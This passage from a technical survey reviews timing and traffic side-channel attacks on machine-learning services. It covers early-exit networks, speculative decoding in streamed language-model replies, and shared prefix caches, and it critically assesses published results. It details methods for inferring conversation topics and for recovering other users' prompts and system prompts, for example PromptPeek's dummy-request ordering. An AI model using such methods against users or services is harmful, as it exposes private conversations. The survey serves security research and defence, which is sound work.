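How much the ten decisions help depends on how the blocks are built. The datasets had no natural order, so for most tests the researchers built each block from eight random examples of one class and two examples of any class. Random examples of a class provide fairly independent evidence, probably more independent than ten consecutive seconds of one person walking. In another test, the researchers built each block from an example and its nine closest neighbours in the data. On the activity task, the attack was then right 41.6 per cent of the time,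 compared with 36.6 per cent from single decisions on unordered data. This is a modest gain for ten times as many observations, and it fits the earlier point that six photographs of one mole may reveal little more than one.

A server that answers every query gives an observer more detailed information than a sensor that either transmits or stays silent, because reply times can distinguish more than two exits. Kannan and colleagues simulated an attacker who could see exactly which exit a network used. They compared the attack's accuracy with its accuracy when exits were chosen at random. On average across four tasks, it was 2.20 times as high for networks with two exits, 2.53 times with three and 2.79 times with four. They also proposed ways of choosing exits that leak less information.

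### Leaks in networks that are not adaptive

Even in an ordinary network, the time a layer takes can vary slightly from picture to picture. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Whispering MLaaS*, found this variation in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. It comes from max pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. PyTorch's code for ordinary processors reads the values in order and updates a running maximum whenever it finds a larger one. A window containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order takes four updates, while one containing 4, 3, 2 and 1 takes only one. The total number of updates over thousands of windows, and so the time the layer takes, depends on the picture.

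Shukla and colleagues compared the average running times of the ten CIFAR10 classes on a small network. They could tell apart 42 of the 45 possible pairs of classes on one Intel processor and 37 on another. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shukla, Alam and colleagues reported an attack that identified the class with 99.35 per cent accuracy. When they rewrote the max-pooling code so that it always made the same number of updates, accuracy fell to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. So max pooling caused the timing differences that the attack used. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the issue as valid in February 2022.

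The 2022 attack's result of 99.35 per cent can be reconciled with Akinsanya and Brennan's finding that ordinary networks leak almost nothing, even though AlexNet and VGG-16 also use max pooling, because the two attacks had very different information. Akinsanya and Brennan's attack used the time for one picture, averaged over five measurements on a local network. The 2022 attack used 100 pictures of the same class for each guess and timed each picture 500 times, with a timer on the machine that ran the neural network. Each guess therefore took 50,000 timings, and the attacker had to know that all the pictures belonged to one class. Averaging this many timings can expose differences far too small to see in a single reply.

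The 99.35 per cent may also overstate how well the attack recognises classes. The 2022 description suggests that the researchers timed the same 100 pictures of each class repeatedly to build both the training and the test cases. If so, the attack may have learned to recognise ten particular sets of pictures. Ten random sets of mixed classes might also have had distinct average times, and timing them in the same way would show how much of the accuracy comes from the class. The experiment shows that max pooling leaks something about the input, but it is weak evidence that an observer could classify a new photograph from the timing of one reply.

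Timing varies similarly in object detectors during non-maximum suppression, the step that discards overlapping boxes. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) reports that the time for this step can vary even when the number of comparisons hardly does, because the time to compare two boxes depends on their sizes.

### Later tests and transformers

In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that an observer close to the machine can identify the exit very reliably from running time. They timed three networks with six exits each. On a graphics processor, the smallest gap between neighbouring exits was 0.26 milliseconds, and they identified the exit correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. They did slightly better inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides the data even from the machine's owner, because the network ran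 more slowly there and the gaps were larger. They took these measurements from the cloud provider's position. Akinsanya and Brennan's round trips varied by more than a millisecond, which would hide a gap of 0.26 milliseconds in many single measurements.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the exit reveals properties that a network was not trained to recognise. One network identified 50 people from photographs, 14.5 per cent of which showed white men. Among the pictures that left at the most revealing exit, the share was 36 per cent, but only 16 per cent of all the pictures of white men left there. For a network trained to classify race, children appeared in 16.4 per cent of all pictures and in only 18.5 per cent of those that left at the most revealing exit. An unaltered network therefore seems to leak much less about unrelated properties than about its own task. To infer such properties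 reliably, Tian and colleagues had to retrain the network to leak them, a possibility that Akinsanya and Brennan had listed as future work.

The six networks in Akinsanya and Brennan's study are all convolutional, which means they apply small filters across the picture. Newer image models often use transformers instead, which can also have early exits. *GATEBLEED* (2025) recovered the exit decisions of both an early-exit transformer and a convolutional network from the timing of a matrix accelerator built into the processor.

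Some vision-language models, which accept pictures along with text, prepare a picture differently depending on its resolution, so the time this takes can vary before the main network starts. *Shape and Substance* (2026) tested such models on desktop computers, using 250 synthetic pictures per category, and found differences in total running time large enough for an attacker without special privileges on the machine to measure. These differences come from the picture's dimensions rather than how hard it is to classify, so removing early exits would not affect them.

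### What the attacker needs

Akinsanya and Brennan's attacker needs labelled pictures that resemble the victim's. In the experiments, the researchers drew both from the same test set, so they resembled each other as closely as possible. A real attacker might have mole pictures from a public archive, while the victim's pictures come from a different camera and different patients.

Kannan and colleagues found that a poorer match weakens the attack considerably but doesn't stop it. They trained an attack on one collection of handwritten digits and tried it on another whose images had been prepared differently. Its accuracy fell from 27.4 to 20.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent with random exits. They also tested an attacker who had no access to the victim's network or its training data and had to build a substitute. One substitute for the handwritten-digit network was trained on recordings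 of spoken digits. The attack still reached 20.2 per cent, because the two networks had similar exit rates for some digits, such as zero and seven, though not for others, such as six. Across five substitutes for four tasks, the attack was on average 1.56 times as accurate as it was against random exits.

The attacker also has to send many queries. Timing 2,400 mole pictures five times each takes 12,000 requests, and doing the same for the 10,000 CIFAR10 test pictures takes 50,000. A provider might notice this, although an attacker could spread the requests over weeks. A victim normally sends each picture only once. If the researchers scored the attack on averages of five timings, as their description suggests, the reported accuracies are somewhat higher than an eavesdropper would achieve from that one noisy reply.

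The server must also handle pictures one at a time. Many services process pictures in batches, and if the server waits for a whole batch before it replies, the slowest picture determines the time for all of them. In the balanced mole test, 23.35 per cent of RANet's pictures fell into the fast cluster. The chance that all eight pictures in a batch of unrelated pictures would be fast is about one in 113,000, so an observer would almost never see a fast reply. A server that processes batches but returns each answer as soon as it is ready could still leak information.

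Finally, the attacker must know when the victim sends a picture and which reply belongs to it. This is fairly easy for the sensor, because Kannan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how often it takes readings. On a website, the eavesdropper must distinguish the upload from other encrypted traffic, such as requests for page elements. This is probably manageable on a quiet connection, because an upload is usually much larger than those requests and the eavesdropper can still see the size and direction of the packets. It would be harder if the health worker uploaded several photographs at once, since the replies might overlap or arrive out of order.

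## What the pace of a reply reveals about a conversation with a language model

When a language model streams its reply, an eavesdropper can time each piece as it arrives instead of only the whole reply. The gaps between pieces can reveal how predictable the text is, and the total time can reveal its length.

### How speculative decoding works

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the method. Every round has four steps.

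1. A small draft model continues the text by γ tokens, one at a time.
2. The large target model processes the text and all γ proposals in a single pass. This gives its own probabilities for each proposed position and for the position after the last one.
3. The system goes through the proposals from left to right. It keeps a token if the target model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q, where p is the target model's probability and q is the draft model's.
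4. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model rates higher than the draft model did. If it rejects nothing, the target model's pass supplies one extra token.

If the draft model proposes "Paris" with probability 0.8 and the target model gives it 0.6, the system keeps "Paris" three times out of four. Steps 3 and 4 together ensure that the final text follows the target model's probabilities exactly, so speculative decoding changes only the pace of the reply.

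Each pass of the target model yields between one token and γ + 1. Call the average chance of keeping a proposed token the acceptance rate, α. If that chance is the same at every position and independent of what happened before,

expected tokens per target pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α)

The 1 stands for the token that every pass yields, α for the chance of a second token, α² for the chance of a third, and so on. With γ = 4, an acceptance rate of 0.9 gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1 tokens. An acceptance rate of 0.5 gives about 1.9, so predictable text arrives about twice as fast as unpredictable text.

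Drafting also takes time, but this reduces the speed-up for both kinds of text by the same factor. Leviathan and colleagues divide the speed-up by γc + 1, where c is the time one run of the draft model takes divided by the time one run of the target model takes. In their experiments, c was always below 0.05. At 0.05, the two speed-ups would fall from 4.1 to 3.4 and from 1.9 to 1.6.

Acceptance rates averaged over whole topics differ much less than those in this example. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured rates of 0.565 for chat, 0.538 for code and 0.518 for mathematics. With γ = 4, the formula gives 2.2 tokens per pass for chat and 2.0 for mathematics. Individual tokens varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Even an eavesdropper who could see every acceptance would need about 370 independent proposals for the gap between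 chat and mathematics to reach twice the standard error. Average speed is therefore a poor guide to the topic, and an attack has to use the pattern of fast and slow stretches within the reply.

Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, describe later forms of speculative decoding that replace the draft model with small prediction heads attached to the target model, or that look up likely continuations in existing text. They note that widely used serving software supports speculative decoding and that many operators turn it on to save money. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *NetEcho* that DeepSeek uses a related technique, multi-token prediction, in its live service.

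Tokens accepted in the same pass become ready together, and a pause follows while the next round runs. An eavesdropper sees a burst of packets and then a gap if the service sends each token in its own packet, or a larger packet if it bundles the tokens. Many published attacks use both signals.

### Telling two kinds of conversation apart

Carlini and Nasr started with the easiest version of the attack, in which the eavesdropper knows that the user has sent one of two prompts, either a request for the first 50 numbers in order or a request for 50 random numbers. They ran open models on their own server with five efficient inference methods, including speculative decoding. For each method, they recorded the gaps between packets for 100 queries and fitted a statistical model to them. The attack distinguished the two prompts almost every time with all five methods. Consecutive numbers are among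 the most predictable text a model can produce and random numbers are among the least, so the test mainly proves that the timing channel exists.

In a more realistic test, simulated users asked for either medical advice or programming help, and ChatGPT wrote their follow-up messages for up to eight more rounds. The researchers trained a classifier on one set of conversations and tested it on another. After ten messages, it identified the topic correctly 89.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time, depending on which of the five inference methods was used. Accuracy rose as the conversations went on because every reply added evidence about the same topic. Carlini and Nasr warn against using these figures to rank the methods, which ran on different models.

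The eavesdropper still had only two topics to choose from. Replies about programming also contain code, which has distinctive timing because brackets, indentation and repeated variable names are easy to predict. The attack may therefore be better at distinguishing code from prose than one subject from another, and two medical topics could be much harder to tell apart.

### ChatGPT and Claude in 2024

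To find out whether commercial services had the same weakness, Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy and hard requests. An easy request was to count to 100, and a hard one was to write a program that checks whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release answered both equally fast. The November 2023 and January 2024 previews answered easy requests about 10 per cent faster than hard ones, and the April 2024 release answered them twice as fast. This twofold difference is close to the ratio in the example above, although Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using. Their two-prompt attack also became more accurate with each release.

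GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models, but the attack still told the two number prompts apart 94.7 per cent of the time. Both kinds of reply had a similar pace until around the 50th token, when the replies with numbers in order began to pause and then deliver two tokens in quick succession. The replies with random numbers kept the same pace, so most of the information came from only part of the reply.

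Claude 3 Opus seemed safe at first, because the attack was right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the tenth gap between packets in one reply and the tenth in another could belong to different tokens. But each token came with its own formatting of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr used the sizes to work out the time per token, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

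Carlini and Nasr also attacked the ChatGPT website. They asked 40 medical and programming questions 20 times each, and the attack identified the topic from a single reply 79 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o. In another test, they requested 300 three-paragraph stories in each of ten languages. The attack identified the language correctly 49 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 48 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to recognise. They used only the first 400 packets of each reply, so that its total length could not reveal the language.

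These website figures reflect packet sizes as well as timing. The statistical model that had worked on the programming interface succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time on the website, so the researchers switched to a neural network and gave it both kinds of data. In the topic test, each question appeared 20 times, so the network could have learned to recognise individual questions rather than topics, unless the researchers used different questions for training and testing.

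All these results describe services as they were in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the models since then, and a timing profile can go out of date within weeks.

### Recognising one question out of fifty

Wei and colleagues imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions. The attacker asks each question up to 30 times in advance and records how many tokens or bytes each round of speculation produces. A classifier then compares the victim's reply with these records to identify the question. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

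The table shows accuracy for four kinds of speculation at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies between answers to the same question.

| Method | Source of the proposals | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Matching passages in a store of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
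| EAGLE | The target model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Accuracy falls for three of the methods as the wording varies more, because the attacker's records then match the victim's reply less closely. REST's accuracy hardly changes, because its proposals come from a fixed store and its pattern of acceptances is more stable.

In the EAGLE test, the server was more than 1,500 miles from the user. At a temperature of 0.3, an attack using packet sizes identified the question 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent for an attack using the gaps between packets. When Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server by adding random variation to the time of each round, the timing attack's success rate fell to 6.4 per cent. At a temperature of 0.8 on the busy server, it was 2.4 per cent, close to guessing.

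The comparison slightly understates the role of timing, because the packet-size attack used some timing as well. The modified server sent every token in its own packet, and the researchers reconstructed the size of each round by adding up packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. The attack's accuracy is identical with and without the simulated load, which suggests that the simulation never changed how the packets were grouped. A busy server would probably make those groups a little harder to separate, but this seems very unlikely to close a gap between 77.6 and 14.4 per cent.

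Accuracy was near 100 per cent when the attacker knew that the victim's question was one of 50 and had rehearsed all of them. When Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the questions for the test, accuracy fell to 18.8 per cent for LADE, 20 per cent for BiLD and 40 per cent for REST. They also tried an attacker who did not know the list and rehearsed questions about 50 common diseases instead. Here they counted a guess as right if the guessed disease had similar symptoms to the real one. The attack was right 23 to 25 per cent of the time for LADE and BiLD and about 35 per cent for REST, compared with 6 per cent for random guesses. So the speculation pattern carries some information about the subject, but most of the accuracy in the first test comes from having rehearsed the exact question.

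The wording of the question matters less than the content of the answer. In one version of the test, all 50 questions began by asking for the symptoms of some disease, but accuracy still reached 90.8 per cent for LADE, 95.2 for BiLD and 99.6 for REST.

REST can also leak the contents of its store of text. Any group of tokens that it accepts together must already be in the store, so a user can work out what the store contains by noting which parts of a reply arrive in groups. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by asking a model to keep extending the phrases they had already found. The leak is harmless if the store contains only public text, but an operator might fill it with other users' conversations.

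### Finding one topic in open traffic

An eavesdropper on a real network does not have a list of 50 questions to choose from. In the Whisper Leak experiment, McDonald and Bar Or looked for one target question, whether money laundering is legal, among varied background traffic made up of unrelated questions from the website Quora. They sent 100 phrasings of the target question 100 times each to each of 28 commercial models, adding a few extra spaces so that stored replies would not distort the results. They then trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on 20 phrasings that the classifiers had not seen.

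McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. Flagging fewer conversations usually raises precision, while flagging more raises recall. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. They put random guessing at 50 per cent in this test.

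The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models when it had both packet sizes and times. With times alone, the best score for each model ranged from 57.6 to 85.4 per cent, with a median of about 72, compared with a median of about 98 for sizes alone. Timing therefore leaked some information for almost every model, but packet sizes accounted for most of the attack's success.

Timing mattered more where the service bundled many tokens into each packet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and packet times alone scored 83.4 per cent, compared with 78.5 for packet sizes alone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku sent about six at a time, and either kind of evidence alone scored about 80 per cent, while the two together scored 91. A large bundle hides the lengths of individual tokens, but the gap before it still shows how long those tokens took to produce.

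Bundling does not explain all the differences between models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models sent four or five tokens at a time and still scored 99 per cent, while Amazon's Nova Pro sent one at a time and scored only 77.5 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, scored 83.5 per cent. Despite that score, if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target, only 0.4 per cent of the flagged conversations would be targets, even if the attacker settled for catching one target in 20.

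This test is closer to open traffic than a choice between 50 known questions is, because the background questions cover many subjects and the classifiers had not seen the target phrasings used in the test. They may have seen the background questions, since McDonald and Bar Or describe holding back only target phrasings. The target is also very narrow. Nearly all the 100 phrasings ask about the law on money laundering, and most of the replies probably begin by saying that it is illegal, so the classifiers may have learned to detect that one answer. A user who asks how to move cash through a restaurant is also talking about money laundering, but would get a quite different reply. McDonald and Bar Or say that a wider range of related questions remains to be explored.

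They collected all their data before several providers changed their services in response, so the scores do not describe those services today.

### How much comes from timing alone

Timing was more informative in a more recent benchmark. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models on their own server. The prompts covered six categories, namely summaries, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. A classifier had to identify the category of a prompt it had never seen, using only the traffic from the model to the user. It was right 67.4 per cent of the time with all the available evidence, 55.4 per cent with timing alone and 49.1 per cent with packet sizes alone.

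The table compares these results with the earlier ones, in per cent. The Whisper Leak row gives the median area under the precision–recall curve, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Test | Guessing | Timing alone | Packet sizes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, Claude 3 Opus (Carlini and Nasr) | 50 | 60 | – | 100 |
| One of 50 questions, EAGLE (Wei and colleagues) | 2 | 14.4 | 77.6 | – |
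| Money laundering, 28 models (McDonald and Bar Or) | 50 | 72 | 98 | – |
| One of six categories, open models (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 16.7 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 67.4 |

Part of the reason for the difference is probably that Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic at its source, on a server they controlled, where random delays from a long connection or from other customers could hardly affect the times. Their categories also differ in form as well as subject, as a summary and a mathematical proof do. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, the two categories with the most similar average gaps between packets.

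The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. It contains 60,000 recordings but only ten prompts per category, and each round of testing tested the classifier on two new prompts from each category. A hundred recordings of the same prompt provide little evidence of how the attack would do on other prompts. The result is reasonable evidence that timing can reveal the kind of task, but the exact accuracy could easily change with a different set of prompts.

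The traffic also reveals which model is answering. Among ten candidate models, Pouryousef and colleagues identified the correct one 95.7 per cent of the time with all the evidence and 66.5 per cent with timing alone. This helps an eavesdropper who does not know which service the victim uses, because a timing profile is useful only for the system on which they built it.

### What the length of a reply reveals

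Some services finish the whole reply before sending it all at once. This removes the gaps between tokens, but an eavesdropper can still measure the total time. *Time Will Tell* studied what that time reveals in two settings where the length of the reply depends on private information.

The pace of a reply can reveal the language of a translation, because language models split some languages into many more tokens than others. Suppose two translations are both 600 bytes long, but one takes 150 tokens and the other 300. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs three seconds for the first and six for the second. An eavesdropper knows the size of the encrypted reply and can divide that by the reply time to estimate the bytes per token. The ratio between the sizes of the reply and the request gives a second clue. For one model, Tower, each clue alone identified the language about 70 per cent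 of the time, and the two together did so 82.5 per cent of the time.

Those figures were based on exact token counts. In a test between Ohio and Oregon, the researchers used measured times instead. Their average accuracy was 83.2 per cent for Tower, 75.8 for M2M100 and 81.3 for MBart50, with ten or more possible languages for each model. They always identified Chinese and Russian correctly on all three models. Languages with a shared history were harder to identify, and accuracy for Spanish on Tower was only 51.8 per cent.

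The attack needed 50 requests from the same user into the same language to reach these levels. With exact token counts, the average fell to 66.3 per cent for ten requests and 48 per cent for one. More requests help because each one contains a new sentence.

The second setting is classification with an explanation, where a company might ask a language model to sort messages into two groups and justify each decision. If the model tends to write longer explanations for one label, an attacker can use the response time to guess the label. For example, Gemma2-9B wrote longer explanations when it labelled two arguments as dissimilar. The attack identified the label from exact token counts about 63 to 67 per cent of the time across 12 tasks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Companies often include a few worked examples in the prompt, and if these happen to exaggerate the model's tendency,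 the attack's accuracy rises by about 15 percentage points.

The researchers also tried the attack over the internet on GPT-4o, with examples of that kind. The correlation between time and token count was 0.37, compared with at least 0.987 for every model on their own machine, perhaps because of speculative decoding or other customers' requests. To compensate, they sent their own requests every minute to measure the service's current speed. With this correction, the attack identified the label 74.7 per cent of the time.

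An operator can turn speculative decoding off, but the leak through output length would remain.

### Hidden reasoning and agents

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most large providers keep the full reasoning hidden, show at most a summary and charge for every token of it. In one example, a model used 2,624 reasoning tokens for a single request. At 100 tokens per second, that would delay the answer by about 26 seconds. An eavesdropper can easily see such a delay, which should reveal roughly how hard the question was for the model.

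It is less clear how much the initial delay would reveal about the subject, because every field has easy and hard questions. The Whisper Leak experiment included OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. With times alone, the best score for o1-mini was 64.6 per cent, somewhat below the median for all 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or did not report the initial delay separately, but if it had identified the target question reliably, the score should have been much higher. Their target question is easy, though, and a hard one might stand out more.

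Agents produce a richer timing pattern. In an agent, a language model plans a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and uses the results to decide what to do next. *ANT* (2026), a collection of recorded agent traffic, shows bursts of packets near the start of each step. An eavesdropper can therefore tell roughly when each step begins without reading the content.

Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and bug fixing. Using all the traffic data, their classifier identified the kind of task about 85 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. When they removed everything that depended on packet sizes or volumes, leaving only the timing, number and direction of packets, it was still right 54 per cent of the time for teams whose members all talked to each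 other and 58.7 per cent for teams with a central planner. With sizes included but traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5 and 78 per cent for the same two kinds of team.

This attack also depends on training the classifier in advance on a similar system. When the classifier was trained on one way of organising the team of agents and tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. All the agents ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so the experiment does not show how well a profile learned from one model would work on another.

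Traffic can also identify the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that AgentPrint, an attack from 2025, recognised which agent had produced a traffic recording with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* assesses the method for companies that want to find unauthorised agents, and lists drawbacks that would also apply to an eavesdropper: someone has to capture traffic on the network path and train a separate classifier for each agent and provider, and the answer is only a probability.

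### From topics to whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct what the user and the model wrote. Their attacker first uses the same application as the victim to build a database of conversations and the traffic each one produced. The attacker then finds the conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's and gives them to a language model as examples. That model writes a reply that fits the victim's traffic, including the number of tokens and characters, and guesses the prompt that could have led to it. The attacker repeats the last steps to improve the guess.

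Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70 per cent of the content, on average, in medical and legal applications built on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They recovered 80 per cent of prompts and 65 per cent of replies in medical conversations, and 55 per cent of prompts and 80 per cent of replies in legal ones. An earlier attack that used only token lengths had reconstructed 27 per cent of replies, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

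The attack recovers a paraphrase, and an attempt counts as a success if the paraphrase is at least 50 per cent similar in meaning to the original. Conversations in a narrow application already resemble each other. Two patients who fill in the same medical questionnaire will produce similar prompts even if they have different illnesses, so some of the 70 per cent probably comes from knowing the application. Scoring a random conversation from the attacker's database on the same scale would help show how much. The attack also uses packet sizes as well as times, so it does not show what an eavesdropper could reconstruct from timing alone.

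Zhang and colleagues also examined seven common ways of deploying a language model in 2025 and found full defences in only one. OpenAI, for example, disguised packet sizes on its chat website but not for programs that called its models directly, as many medical and legal applications do. Those programs received tokens in bundles. With 10,000 recorded conversations from each field, a classifier could still identify the topic about 90 per cent of the time.

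## What shared caches reveal about other users' prompts

An attacker who shares a cache with the victim can guess what the victim wrote, send the guesses as prompts, and time the replies, without capturing the victim's traffic. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and can send the guesses after the victim has gone offline.

The attacker learns what somebody wrote but usually not who wrote it. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) describe this in *InputSnatch* as an important limit of their attack. This limit does not apply if the prompt contains a name or an account number.

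### How a prefix cache works

A transformer interprets each token using the tokens before it. Every layer computes a key and a value for each token, both lists of numbers. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to a later one, and the value contains the information passed to that later token. Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so serving software keeps them in memory.

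A token's key and value depend only on that token and the tokens before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 500 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens. A prefix cache keeps these numbers after the first request has finished, so the server only has to compute them for the rest of the second prompt. The match has to start at the first token, so the values cached for "Please translate this" can't be reused for "Translate this".

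The serving engine vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and identifies each block by a hash, a short code computed from its content. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the rule as

h₀ = H(block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Each hash includes the one before it, so a block's hash matches only if all the earlier blocks match. The server reuses blocks from the start of the prompt up to the first one it cannot find. If two prompts share their first 40 tokens, it reuses two 16-token blocks, or 32 tokens. SGLang, another widely used engine, stores prompt openings in a branching structure called a radix tree and can match them to the exact token.

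On a model with 7 billion parameters, Addagada measured a time to first token of 149.6 milliseconds for a new prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache already held the prompt's first 2,119 tokens. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that caching a single token saves only about 0.45 milliseconds on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Sharing a cache between users can save a lot of computation. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured a reuse rate of 25.5 per cent between users in one collection of conversations, compared with 7.1 per cent within each user's own requests. In a collection of longer conversations, the rates were 9.5 per cent between users and 31.5 per cent within each user's own requests.

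### From yes-or-no answers to text

Suppose an attacker knows that a stored prompt begins "The patient suffers from". The attacker sends that opening followed by "asthma", then by "diabetes", and so on, and limits each reply to one token so that the response time is the time to first token. An unusually fast reply suggests the guess is right. The attacker then adds that word to the known opening and guesses the next one.

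Most guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess reveals little. If a guess has one chance in a thousand of being right, testing it reveals 0.011 bits on average. *Mirage* points out that an attacker therefore has to send many different guesses with the same opening.

How many depends on how many tokens the attacker must get right at once. If each token has c plausible candidates and the cache matches units of K tokens, a unit has up to c^K possible contents. A passage of 16 tokens contains 16/K units, so

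maximum number of guesses = (16/K) · c^K

| Candidates per token | Units of 1 token | Units of 4 tokens | Units of 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 160 | 40,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 152,000 (a whole vocabulary) | 2.4 million | 2 × 10²¹ | 10⁸³ |

A patient attacker can guess even a 16-token unit when each token has two candidates, but not realistically when each has ten. Predictable text is therefore the most exposed, and larger units increase the difference in exposure between predictable and unpredictable text.

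The server also caches the attacker's guesses. If the attacker repeats a guess to average out random delay, the second reply may be fast only because of the first request. The attacker has to clear the cache between timings or find a signal that doesn't require repeating a guess.

### Recovering unknown prompts

Song and colleagues used the first approach to attack system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each user's message. The target chatbot ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SGLang, and the attacker reached it over a local network. The attacker could also send text to the same server without the system prompt in front. The researchers trained a smaller Llama model on a large collection of similar system prompts so that it would produce good guesses.

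With one timing per guess, the attacker recognised 88 per cent of correct tokens but also accepted 10 per cent of wrong ones. With ten timings per guess, the rates were 99 and 0.3 per cent. The attacker also timed a deliberately wrong prompt each time to cancel out changes in the server's speed, so each guess took 20 requests. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses on average, or about 111 requests.

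That count seems to leave out clearing the cache, which took 15 unrelated requests and about five seconds each time. If all ten timings of a guess need a freshly cleared cache, recovering one token takes more than four and a half minutes. Clearing the cache also removes the victim's text. The attacker could put a system prompt back in the cache by sending the chatbot another message, but could not do the same for a private message that someone had sent once. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about system prompts than about private messages.

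Song and colleagues report a recovery accuracy of 89 per cent per token. One missed token ends the recovery, because no later token can match without it, so the chance of recovering 20 in a row is only about 10 per cent. They recovered an average of 11.6 tokens from the more successful half of 200 prompts. Their best result was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 requests. A dozen tokens may reveal that a chatbot is for planning travel, but not the rest of its instructions.

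*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which SGLang serves waiting requests and so does not depend on measuring fractions of a millisecond. By default, SGLang first serves the request with the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests, each consisting of the known opening and one very unlikely token, then candidates that each add a guessed next token to the opening, then more dummies. Once the first dummies have run, every later dummy matches one token more than the known opening. A correct candidate matches just as many tokens because the victim's prompt is in the cache, so its reply arrives between the two groups of dummies. Wrong candidates match only the opening, so their replies arrive last.

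The target was Llama2-13B on one GPU, and the attacker used the same model to generate guesses. The table shows how many prompts the attacker fully recovered and how many guesses were needed per token.

| Prompts | No prior knowledge: complete | Guesses per token | Template known: complete | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks to fill in | 31% | 212 | 94% | 132 |
| Role descriptions with a request | 78% | 126 | 99% | 68 |
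| Instructions with an input | 90% | 172 | 99.7% | 50 |

Wu and colleagues report a 95 per cent success rate for attackers without prior knowledge, but this includes partly recovered prompts. Their counts also exclude dummy requests. The server processed up to 16 requests at once, and the method needs more than 16 dummies on each side of the candidates. With one candidate per round, as in this test, each guess needs at least 34 dummies. The 172 guesses per token in the last row would therefore need nearly 6,000 dummy requests.

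The number of guesses varied widely around these averages. More than 90 per cent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093. Wu and colleagues found that connecting words such as "how" and "is" were easy to guess, and nouns and personal details were hard. Token-by-token attacks are therefore weakest on the words an attacker most wants to know. An attacker who knows the surrounding text has a much easier task.

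### Filling in a known template

Many applications insert a user's details into a fixed template. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the template asks for a diet and exercise plan, and the attacker recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 guesses in total.

Zheng and colleagues tested an attack on a medical form with six fields, including age, gender, diseases and symptoms, using vLLM and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker knew the template and had learned from a collection of patients' conversations which details tend to occur together. The attacker guessed one whole field at a time. vLLM's 16-token blocks did not prevent this, because consecutive fields began at least one block apart. In about 97 per cent of cases with 800-token prompts, the attacker could tell from the response time which fields matched.

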